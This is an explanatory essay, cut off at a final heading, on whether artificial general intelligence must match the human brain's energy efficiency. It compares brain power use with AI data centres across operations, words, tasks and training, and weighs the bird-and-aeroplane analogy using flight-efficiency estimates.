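# Does artificial general intelligence need the energy efficiency of the human brain?

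## What the question asks

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a light bulb. The largest AI data centre tracked by Epoch AI can draw about 1,037 megawatts, or just over a billion watts, for its computing hardware, not counting cooling (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. On these figures, that one data centre can draw as much power as some 50 million brains.

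The ratio of 50 million is rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, estimates capacity rather than consumption, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. A site may also run many unrelated jobs at once, so the ratio does not compare one artificial mind with one human mind.

Even so, the contrast has persuaded many people that energy bears on the prospects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine system that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. The brain is the only thing known to do all of that work, and it runs on about as much power as a light bulb. If machines use far more power and still fall short, they argue, then human-level machine intelligence may be impossible or a long way off, or today's methods may lack something basic.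 Others answer that aeroplanes flew long before any matched the fuel economy of a bird.

### Watts, joules, FLOPs and tokens

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in joules or watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours in a day, or about 410 kilocalories. A machine can draw more power than a brain and still use less energy on a job if it finishes fast enough. For example, a 1,000-watt machine that finishes a job in one minute uses about 17 watt-hours, while a brain that spends an hour on the same job uses 20.

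Energy efficiency is useful output per unit of energy. The term means little without a specified output, such as an arithmetic operation, a word, a finished task or a learned skill. A machine reaches energy parity when it uses no more energy than a human brain for the same output.

Engineers usually count a computer's arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of those steps per second. The supercomputer Frontier, an example Stiefel and Coggan (2023) use in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, draws 21 megawatts to perform 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 12 trillionths of a joule per operation. Nobody can calculate the same figure for a brain with much confidence, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan warn that a FLOP/s figure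 for a nervous system may be a mismeasurement.

Training fits an AI model to data by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Most training happens before release. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The energy used for training is spread over all later requests, but each request uses additional energy for inference. People also have something like a training phase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). Anyone comparing the energy use of a brain and a machine therefore has to decide whether to include the energy used to raise a person.

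Language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A model typically generates its answer one token at a time and does a new round of arithmetic for each, so longer answers use more energy. Any reasoning hidden from the user also adds tokens and uses energy.

### What the brain spends its 20 watts on

Estimates of the brain's power use vary. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, uses the round figure of 20 watts. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, give about 17 watts, and Stiefel and Coggan use 12. These differences hardly matter in a comparison with a data centre, and what the figure includes matters more.

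An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The share is higher in early childhood, while the brain is building and remodelling its connections. Jamadar and colleagues put it at up to half, and *From fossils to mind*, a paper on human brain evolution, puts the peak above 60%.

Most of that energy goes on signalling, or on keeping cells ready to signal. A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms through it. This works like charging a battery, which every signal drains a little. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and the synapses, which are the junctions between neurons. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling takes about 70% of the energy in grey matter, including 49% for transmission across synapses and 9% for the electrical pulses that neurons fire. Holding the resting voltage takes another 20%,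 and general upkeep of the cells 11%. In white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, signalling takes 18%, and resting voltage and upkeep take 82%.

Jamadar and colleagues found that goal-directed mental work raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or one watt out of 20. The other 19 watts support work that continues at rest, including consolidating memories and monitoring temperature, blood sugar and breathing. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault argues in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body and get it through a complicated world.

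The power used for thinking can be put at 0.1, 1 or 20 watts, depending on which of the brain's activities are counted. Twenty watts is the fairest figure to compare with a whole machine, because the brain can't do its 0.1 watts of computing with the rest switched off. The narrower counts include only work that resembles computing, since a computer has no body to manage. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* assigns 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication.

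Evolution kept the brain's energy use low because neurons need a lot of energy and food was scarce. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated the glucose that each neuron uses in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that it varied by only 40%. A brain with twice the neurons therefore needs about twice the energy. van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, argue that the ability to supply this energy limited brain size across the vertebrates. A young animal has to fuel its brain before that brain is much use for finding food, and on their account large brains evolved where parents provided the energy that the young could not yet get for themselves.

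Individual neurons also save energy. According to Quanta Magazine, a neuron would transmit the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but the average is about four, and only around a fifth of the signals that reach a synapse get across. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey says this is because evolution maximised information per unit of energy, which favours a rate below ten firings a second.

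Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) observed this trade-off in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. They underfed mice for two to three weeks, down to 85% of their body weight, and then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons fired as often as those of well-fed mice but used 29% less energy on the excitatory currents that drive them. They also became less precise. Their tuning to the orientation of a pattern broadened by 32%, and the mice did worse at fine visual discrimination. The result qualifies a statement by van Schaik and colleagues that brains cannot cut their energy use in times of starvation, since at least one region of the mouse brain can.

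Riaz (2026), in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, gives two reasons the brain needs so little energy. The brain uses energy only where it needs to, and it keeps memory and processing in the same place, at the synapse, whereas an ordinary chip must move data between the two. These are probably only part of the explanation, and Wang still calls it unclear why the brain works so efficiently.

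In *Thinking Takes Energy*, a Bielefeld University press release on AlphaGalileo, the researcher Philipp Haueis describes machine learning as "unconstrained by biology". Its designers still have to work within budgets and the limits of grid connections, but a data centre can keep running inefficient machines as long as somebody pays for them.

### Impossible, unaffordable, or missing something

People who draw a conclusion about AGI from the energy gap may mean any of three claims, and often mean more than one.

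The impossibility claim is that AGI cannot exist unless it matches the brain's energy efficiency. A single less efficient AGI would refute it. Few people defend the claim without qualification. Stiefel and Coggan come closest when they call present-day semiconductor computing "a significant if not insurmountable barrier" to any AGI. But they do not think AGI is impossible in principle, and they suggest that technology modelled more closely on biology might overcome the barrier. In an earlier essay, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from the amount of energy computing uses that machines on a par with the brain were far off. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) is a reply to that essay.

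The affordability claim is that AGI cannot be cheap or widespread unless it matches the brain's energy efficiency. A prototype would not refute this claim, because testing it requires comparing what the machine costs to run with what its work is worth. People mainly concerned with the growth of AI infrastructure tend towards this view, though usually in a milder form. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, for example, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) want AI to borrow from neurobiology so that the industry can keep growing sustainably. Their point is about AI in general and does not require matching the brain. Participants in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Brain efficiency: much more than you wanted to know*, disagree over whether energy is a "taut constraint" on AGI at all.

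The missing-algorithms claim is that today's AI uses so much energy because it works in the wrong way, a problem that free electricity would not fix. Its advocates are mostly neuroscientists and others who want AI to borrow more from the brain. Chiel and colleagues point out that an artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies one simple function, while a living neuron's shape, chemistry and rhythms all affect what it computes. They add that no current AI model even attempts the "dynamical thinking" at which humans excel. A rival explanation is that much of the energy gap between AI and the brain comes from hardware, such as the need to move data between memory and processor that Riaz describes, in which case the algorithms might be adequate.

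If AGI cannot exist without parity, it cannot be affordable without parity either. But it could exist without parity and still be unaffordable. Suppose a company builds one machine that can do any intellectual work a capable adult can do, at about the pace of one adult, and that it draws a gigawatt from its own power station. A dedicated power station is realistic, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's data-centre programme will use on-site natural gas plants. Such a machine would disprove the impossibility claim. Yet Stiefel and Coggan put the generating capacity of the United States in 2022 at about 1.2 trillion watts, enough for 1,200 of these machines if the country switched off everything else. AGI would be a national facility, like a particle accelerator, until the machines became far more efficient. How far their power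 draw would have to fall to make them affordable, and whether it would have to reach 20 watts, depends on the price of electricity and the value of the work.

The machine in this story may need a gigawatt because its designers overlooked some trick that neurons use, or because it runs an excellent algorithm on inefficient chips. Its existence therefore doesn't show whether the missing-algorithms claim is true.

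### Definitions with a price in them

Whether the machine with its own power station counts as AGI depends on the definition. If AGI is a system that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do, the machine counts however much electricity it uses. OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," also sets no limit on running costs.

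Other definitions do include cost. In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues ask about "high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI, which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The gigawatt machine fails that test because its electricity alone costs more than human workers would. If AGI is defined this way, the affordability claim becomes part of the impossibility claim, because a system too expensive to use is not AGI. Two people who define AGI differently can therefore disagree about whether it needs an efficient machine while agreeing on every fact about the machine. Even the definition that includes cost doesn't limit energy use directly, so a machine could use many times the energy of a brain and still be cheaper than a human worker.

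Stiefel and Coggan hold that two systems can be equally intelligent only if they carry out computations of the same order of complexity per unit of time. A machine that did all of a person's intellectual work with much less computation would be an AGI by the plain definition but not by theirs.

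## Ways of measuring the energy gap

Today's machines can be much more energy-efficient than the brain or thousands of times less efficient, depending on which output is compared. A definition of AGI specifies which tasks a machine has to do, but not which output to use for this comparison.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025) made several of these comparisons in *More than MACs* while looking for what engineers could still learn from the brain. The paper concluded that the cost of memory, the need to serve many users at once and the limited ability of AI models to keep learning are now bigger problems than energy per operation or per word.

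### Operations per joule

Counting the brain's operations requires choosing a biological event to treat as an arithmetic operation. Olin-Ammentorp uses the synaptic operation, a signal arriving at a synapse, and treats each one as equal to one multiplication in an artificial neural network. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and its neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average by Olin-Ammentorp's figures. Multiplying the two gives 70 to 700 trillion synaptic operations a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, or 3.5 to 35 TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt).

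The supercomputer Frontier performs about 0.08 trillion operations per joule, so on this measure the brain is 40 to 400 times as efficient. But Frontier's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than a neural network needs. AI chips save energy by multiplying 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Olin-Ammentorp compared 170 of these chips with the brain and found that most fell short of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some of the low-precision ones approached or passed it. If the trend in chip efficiency continues, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within about ten years. Using low-precision chips for the comparison seems fair, since one estimate is that a synapse's strength holds only 4.7 bits of information.

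The range for the brain is less certain than it looks. Using Quanta Magazine's average of four firings a second instead of 0.7 would raise it to between 20 and 200 trillion operations per joule. Then counting only the fifth of signals that cross the synapse would bring it back down to between 4 and 40 trillion.

A more doubtful assumption is that one synaptic operation equals one multiplication. Olin-Ammentorp calls this equation "undoubtedly reductive", because a real synapse releases chemicals with variable timing and considerable randomness. If reproducing one synaptic event takes a hundred multiplications, the brain is a hundred times more efficient than the estimate suggests, and detailed brain simulations would need even more per event. However, a machine may be able to do the same job without matching the brain's operations. Operations per joule measures the efficiency of the components,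 but not how many operations an intellectual task takes.

### Joules per word

Language gives a more direct comparison, because people and models both produce it. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running at 20 watts uses about 6 joules per word. Across the usual range of 100 to 300 words a minute, the figure falls from 12 joules to 4.

To estimate the energy machines use per word, Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), a public set of measurements, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than people do. Two tokens per word is probably too many for English, which would make the estimate for the models slightly too high. *AgentStop* (2026), a paper about running AI on personal devices, equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words.

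More recent measurements also suggest that a language model can use less energy per word than a person. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 generative models, including Qwen 3 32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In ordinary conversation on a single Nvidia B200 chip, it used as little as 0.15 joules per token, or 0.3 joules per word. That figure covers only the chip, and Chung and colleagues put AI chips at 50–70% of a data centre's power, so the full figure may be nearer 0.6 joules per word, still a tenth of the human one.

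These results depend on batching. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves only one request, this fetching dominates the energy bill. A busy server fetches the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token with a simple formula:

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of fetching the model, and m is the energy that each request adds. If k is 30 joules and m is half a joule, a request served alone uses 30.5 joules per token, one in a batch of ten uses 3.5, and one in a batch of a hundred uses 0.8. Beyond that, larger batches save little, since the energy per token can never fall below m. They also make each user wait longer for the next token, and they take up memory, because the chip has to store the text of every conversation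 in progress.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a whole server, including its fans and power supplies, as it ran the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B on two Nvidia chips. The server used 0.92 joules per token when 16 chat requests arrived every second, and 29.8 joules per token when it worked through mathematics problems one at a time. At two tokens per word, that is about 1.8 joules per word when the server was busy, a third of the energy a human speaker uses, and about 60 when it had a single user, ten times the speaker's figure.

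A brain always has a single user, but it can do without batching because its synapses store a large amount of memory where the processing happens. Olin-Ammentorp estimates their capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for the chip with the most memory among the 170. A robot that had to carry its own computer would lose most of the benefit of batching. An AGI in a data centre would keep that benefit, even with only one client, if it could split the work among many copies of itself.

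The human figure of 6 joules per word can also vary a hundredfold depending on what it includes. Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's whole 20 watts, including what it uses for everything besides talking. Counting only the extra watt that Jamadar and colleagues attribute to goal-directed thought gives 0.3 joules per word, the same as Qwen 3 32B on its chip. But a brain also needs a body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per word.

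The energy used per word also depends on how much reasoning comes before the answer. Reasoning models write out long passages of working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Chung and colleagues found that models solving problems this way wrote ten times as many tokens as models in conversation and used 25 times as much energy per response, 4,625 joules against 184. The energy rose faster than the number of tokens because long responses fill the chip's memory, so it can process fewer requests in a batch. If such a response ended in a 200-word answer, each visible word would have used 23 joules, about four times the human figure. A person would also have had to think before answering, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole task.

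### Joules per finished task

The AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A brain uses 4 watt-hours in that time. Luo and colleagues' server used 87 watt-hours per problem when it ran AIME problems one at a time with the model's reasoning mode on. It generated about 10,500 tokens for each problem. At the energy per token measured on the same server with many chat users, those tokens would have taken only 2.7 watt-hours. A busy server would use somewhat more than that on AIME problems, because long answers reduce the batch size. Most contestants solve fewer than half the problems, so the human energy use per correct answer is also higher than 4 watt-hours.

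Most of what people ask chatbots is easier than that. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) estimates that a typical query to a large model uses 0.31 watt-hours on a well-run server. The companies' own figures are similar, at 0.24 for Google's Gemini and 0.34 for ChatGPT. An estimate of 3 watt-hours circulated for years, until Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* cut it to a tenth by assuming newer hardware and shorter answers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in less than two minutes, so a chatbot that saves its user two minutes of thought is at least as energy-efficient as the brain on that task.

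Longer jobs are more relevant to AGI. In four hours of work, a human brain running at 20 watts uses 80 watt-hours, or 288,000 joules. At the 0.92 joules per token of Luo and colleagues' busy server, that is enough for 313,000 tokens. But Luo and colleagues also ran an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools, and it used 58 joules per token. It had the server to itself, it had to process an ever longer record of its own work, and the server kept drawing power while the agent waited for programs to run. At that rate, 80 watt-hours is enough for only about 5,000 tokens. A job that takes 100,000 tokens would need 26 watt-hours at the busy server's rate, a third of what the brain uses in four hours, or 1,600 watt-hours at the agent's rate, 20 times what the brain uses.

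The agent's real tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects. Each task used about 830 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 41 hours. The benchmark's human annotators judged that most of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A brain uses about 20 watt-hours in an hour, so the agent used at least 40 times as much energy on those tasks as a brain would have. This is close to a worst case, because the test ran one user per server, which no company would do in a commercial service.

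Evidence about commercial agents is less direct, since outsiders can count tokens but cannot meter the servers. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks in which one engineer gave 752 tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An established method that counts only the tokens the agent writes put the total energy use at about 10 kilowatt-hours. But an agent re-reads the stored conversation at every step, and Claude Code re-read about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. Including the energy for this re-reading raised the estimate to 248 kilowatt-hours. Vartziotis and colleagues consider the higher figure to be near the top of the plausible range, and nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long.

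The two totals are 13 and 330 watt-hours per task. At the lower figure, the agent used less energy than a brain if the average task would have taken the engineer more than 40 minutes. At the higher figure, the average task would have had to take more than 16 hours, which seems unlikely when about 15 requests arrived each working day. The engineer's brain also kept running, using about 8 kilowatt-hours over ten 40-hour weeks.

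Other users' estimates fall between these two or near the higher one. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) applied published figures for energy per token to logs of Claude Code sessions and got 1,300 watt-hours on a median day, eight times what a brain uses in eight hours (quoted in Please Engage's *I’m Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage*, 2026). Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* applied three methods to 1,138 prompts and got totals of 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, or about 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt.

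| Output | Machine's energy | How long a 20-watt brain runs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical query to a large model (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds |
| Message to a free chatbot, with a share of development (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | 1.8 minutes |
| Query with long reasoning (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes |
| AIME problem, one at a time (Luo and colleagues) | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours |
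| Claude Code task, two methods (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 13 or 330 Wh | 40 minutes or 16 hours |
| SWE-bench task, one at a time (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 41 hours |

Using less energy per token does not always reduce the energy used per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) examined agents whose models store their parameters as 4-bit numbers, a common way to save energy. These agents generally used less energy per token, but some needed so many more tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task.

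### Energy to learn

The brain's energy advantage is largest in learning. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. If training one large model takes 50 gigawatt-hours, a round figure, it uses some 14,000 times as much energy.

The round figure is plausible for a recent model, though it may be low. Ostrovsky puts the training of recent leading models at around 10²⁶ operations, which would take 50 gigawatt-hours on hardware seven times as efficient as Frontier. Ostrovsky also reports that the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that means electricity alone, the run used roughly 50 gigawatt-hours. If it includes petrol, heating fuel and all other energy, the total is closer to 300 gigawatt-hours, and the ratio to a brain rises above 80,000. Final training runs also took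 less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and models that were never released.

The gap shrinks when the human side includes more than the brain's energy. Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, or as much as raising 200 Americans to the age of 20, including their houses, schools and cars. Olin-Ammentorp counts less than this but more than the brain alone, using 100 watts for the whole body because a person learns by moving about and gathering information. At that rate, 25 years of human life uses about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a model of 10 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

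All these ratios set one model against one person, although a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost and nobody can copy an educated person. The fairer sum spreads the training over everything the model goes on to do:

energy per task = training energy / N + inference energy

where N is the number of tasks. If a model answers a billion queries a day for a year, its 50 gigawatt-hours of training add only 0.14 watt-hours to each.

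The energy used in growing up can be spread over a person's tasks in the same way. Forty years of work at 2,000 hours a year is enough for 20,000 four-hour tasks, so the 3.5 megawatt-hours of growing up add 175 watt-hours to each task and bring the human total to 255. A model that needs 26 watt-hours of inference per task falls below that total after about 220 million tasks, or about 900 million if its development took four times as much energy as the final run. These are large numbers, but Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users. A model that needs 1,600 watt-hours per task, as a lone agent on its own server would, can never fall below the human total, because its inference alone exceeds it. For a widely used system, inference energy therefore matters more to parity than training energy.

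Sam Altman was arguing about this kind of accounting when he said that humans take energy to train. He said it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in reply to a question about the energy that training requires, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. He thought it unfair to compare the training of a model with what a human spends on "one inference query", Futurism reports. On the human side, he counted 20 years of life and food and, in the fuller version that Gizmodo quotes, the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.

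Altman is right that a comparison should treat training the same way for brains and models. But training one model takes as much energy as training thousands of brains, so the comparison supports him only when that energy is spread over a great many uses. Adding evolution reverses the result. If those hundred billion people lived 30 years each on average, their brains used about ten million times the energy of a 50-gigawatt-hour training run. But language models learn from text that those people and their descendants wrote, so the energy of human history should be counted for the models as well.

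The remark also drew moral objections. Futurism called it "tone-deaf" and read it as contempt for the human race. Part of the complaint can be put in terms of energy. Parents don't raise children to produce office work, and those children will eat whether or not anyone builds an AI model, but training a model adds to the world's energy use. A person's brain also keeps using energy after they hand a task to a machine, so the 80 watt-hours in the earlier example are not a saving. This is a good reason not to use energy parity as a measure of environmental impact. It has less bearing on whether AGI is possible, which depends on what the machine needs rather than what the world saves by using it.

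### Intelligence per watt

Some researchers have looked for a single measure to cover every kind of output. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) scores a system on a list of tasks, from 0 for failure to 1 for full success, and adds up the scores, weighted by each task's difficulty. Dividing the system's power by this total gives its watts per unit of intelligence, and a lower number is better.

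When a system's power is divided by its average score across tasks, the weight given to each task can decide which system looks more efficient. Suppose a test has two tasks, writing a report and making an omelette in a strange kitchen. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, say that no existing machine can do the second. A human brain scores 1 on both tasks and uses 20 watts, or 20 watts per unit of intelligence. Suppose a language model's share of its server is 10 watts, and it scores 1 on the report and 0 on the omelette. If the tasks count equally, the model also uses 20 watts per unit. Its figure falls to about 11 if the report carries 90% of the weight and rises to 100 if the omelette does. Joules per finished task has the same problem, because it is undefined for a task the machine cannot finish.

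Perrier also derives a physical minimum for the measure. The derivation depends on assuming that a computer's intelligence cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible steps it performs, such as erasing a bit. Perrier concedes that it is unclear how widely this assumption holds.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes separate measures for learning and acting, both in bits per joule. The first is how much information a system acquires about its surroundings per joule, and the second is how much control its actions give it, per joule, over what it senses next. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that the values are meaningful only for a stated benchmark and a stated boundary around which energy is counted.

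These measures work better for tracking progress among similar machines, where the tasks and the boundary can stay the same. For example, *AgentStop* cites two- to threefold yearly gains in intelligence per watt for language models running on personal devices, on tasks that don't involve agents.

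## The comparison with birds and aeroplanes

The usual reply to the impossibility claim comes from the history of flight. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Birds use much less energy than the first aeroplanes did to move the same weight over the same distance.
2. The first aeroplanes flew anyway.
3. So a machine can gain an ability that animals have without matching their energy efficiency.
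4. Intelligence resembles flight in this respect.
5. So a machine could become an AGI while using much more energy than a brain.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims that measurements can test, and step 3 follows from them. Step 3 is enough to refute the claim that the energy gap alone proves AGI is impossible, because the same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes. Step 5 makes a stronger claim and depends on premise 4, which no fact about aeroplanes can establish.

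### Earlier uses of the analogy

AI researchers were comparing minds with flying machines by the 1970s, though mostly not to make a point about energy. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the comparison to discuss computing speed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he argued that intelligent animals show that AI is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. He thought flight had been so hard because engines delivered too little power for their weight, and wrote that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of the time were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He expected the first successful programs to be clumsy and inefficient, as the first aeroplanes were, and to improve with experience.

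Moravec thought that the gap in speed could close within ten years and that machines might equal humans in the following decade, but they did not. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had already doubted the reasoning in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Moravec thought AI needed the equivalent of more powerful engines, but McCarthy thought it needed the equivalent of a better understanding of aerodynamics. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough.

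Others used the comparison to argue about what AI is. In *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans* (1987), a reply to the philosopher John Searle, a critic of AI, Yazdani and Whitby proposed that the field look for general laws of intelligence that apply to both people and machines, much as aerodynamics applies to anything that flies. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford objected to making imitating humans the goal of AI, writing that "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight." They argued that flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped copying birds and dealt separately with power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering.

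These last two papers are about imitation, which is separate from efficiency. A machine could work quite differently from a brain and still need to be as efficient as one.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the analogy to energy efficiency. He argued against the view that advanced AI is far off because the brain has some important property, such as efficiency or complexity, that nobody knows how to give to a machine. He replied that aeroplanes never needed anything near the energy efficiency of birds. Anyone who argues in this way, he said, has to show both that the property is necessary and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon.

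### How far a joule carries a bird or an aeroplane

For his figures Kokotajlo pointed to a table by AI Impacts, a group that compares evolution with engineering in order to inform forecasts about AI. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) now scores two animals and ten machines on two measures. One multiplies the flyer's mass by the distance it covers and divides by the energy it uses, so moving one kilogram one metre on one joule scores 1. The other leaves out mass and simply divides distance by energy. These are some of the central estimates:

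| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

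On the first measure, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about five times worse than the monarch butterfly and 50 times worse than the wandering albatross. Given the high and low estimates for each, it could have been from 23 to 136 times worse than the albatross.

Measuring distance per unit of energy favours small flyers. A monarch weighs about half a gram, and *Flights of wonder*, the post in which AI Impacts announced its results, notes that it can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. A Boeing 747 weighs hundreds of tonnes, so it comes last. Including mass corrects for this, but counts passengers, fuel and the flyer's own body equally. Neither measure accounts for speed. If only cargo counted, the albatross would score zero. The choice of output matters as much here as in comparing brains with computers.

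The sample is also very small. AI Impacts picked both animals because they are famous for flying long distances, which favours evolution in the comparison, and it chose the machines informally, some "for reasons that are now obscure". It found no data on very small drones. None of the flyers was built or evolved purely to do well on these measures, so AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence about the best evolution or engineers could achieve.

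AI Impacts changed its ranking after Kokotajlo wrote. It had originally found animals ahead of machines on both measures. The albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine when the measure included mass, and the monarch butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient when it didn't. In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an unmanned solar aircraft that weighs 75 kilograms and stays up for weeks. AI Impacts now finds machines ahead by a factor of about 50 on the first measure, while the monarch is still about 200 times as efficient as the best machine on the second.

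The Zephyr's score is too high, however, because it counts only one battery charge. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), the aircraft carries 24 kilograms of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 10.4 kilowatt-hours in all. AI Impacts divided the 56,000 kilometres of a flight in 2022 by this figure. But the aircraft's solar panels recharge the batteries, and as *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (2024) points out, an aircraft of this kind has no source of energy except the sun for sustained flight. AI Impacts also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, but according to the US Army report it quotes, that was the previous record, and the 2022 flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the Zephyr emptied its batteries every night, it used about 62 charges, and its score falls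 from 111.7 to 1.8, slightly below the albatross's. Counting the energy its motors used in daylight would lower the score further.

A little physics gives the same verdict. An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag, which equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. If a fraction η of the energy it uses ends up pushing it forward, then carrying a mass m over a distance d takes

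E = m g d / (η × L/D), so that m d / E = η × (L/D) / g

where g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The expression on the right is AI Impacts' first measure. Even with perfect motors, a score of 111.7 would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100, while the best gliders reach about 70.

The albatross's score has a milder form of the same problem. A score of 2.2 would need a ratio of 22 even if the bird's muscles wasted nothing, and muscles waste most of the energy in food. The wind supplies the rest of the energy, which AI Impacts says its scores leave out. If an albatross with a ratio of 22 had to flap through still air, and a quarter of its food energy became thrust, it would score about 0.56, which is 13 times the Wright Flyer's score but slightly less than the Boeing's.

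Birds may have no general advantage over modern aircraft of their own size. *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021) compared published lift-to-drag ratios for gliding birds and small unmanned aircraft that fly in similar conditions. It found no definitive evidence that any species is more or less efficient than a comparable aircraft. Estimates for birds vary greatly with the measurement method. The ratio also describes only the flyer's shape, not how efficiently its muscles or motors use energy.

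Even after these corrections, the Wright Flyer used several times as much energy as an albatross to move each kilogram one metre, and probably more than ten times as much. It still flew, so premises 1 and 2 are sound.

### The engine had to match muscle

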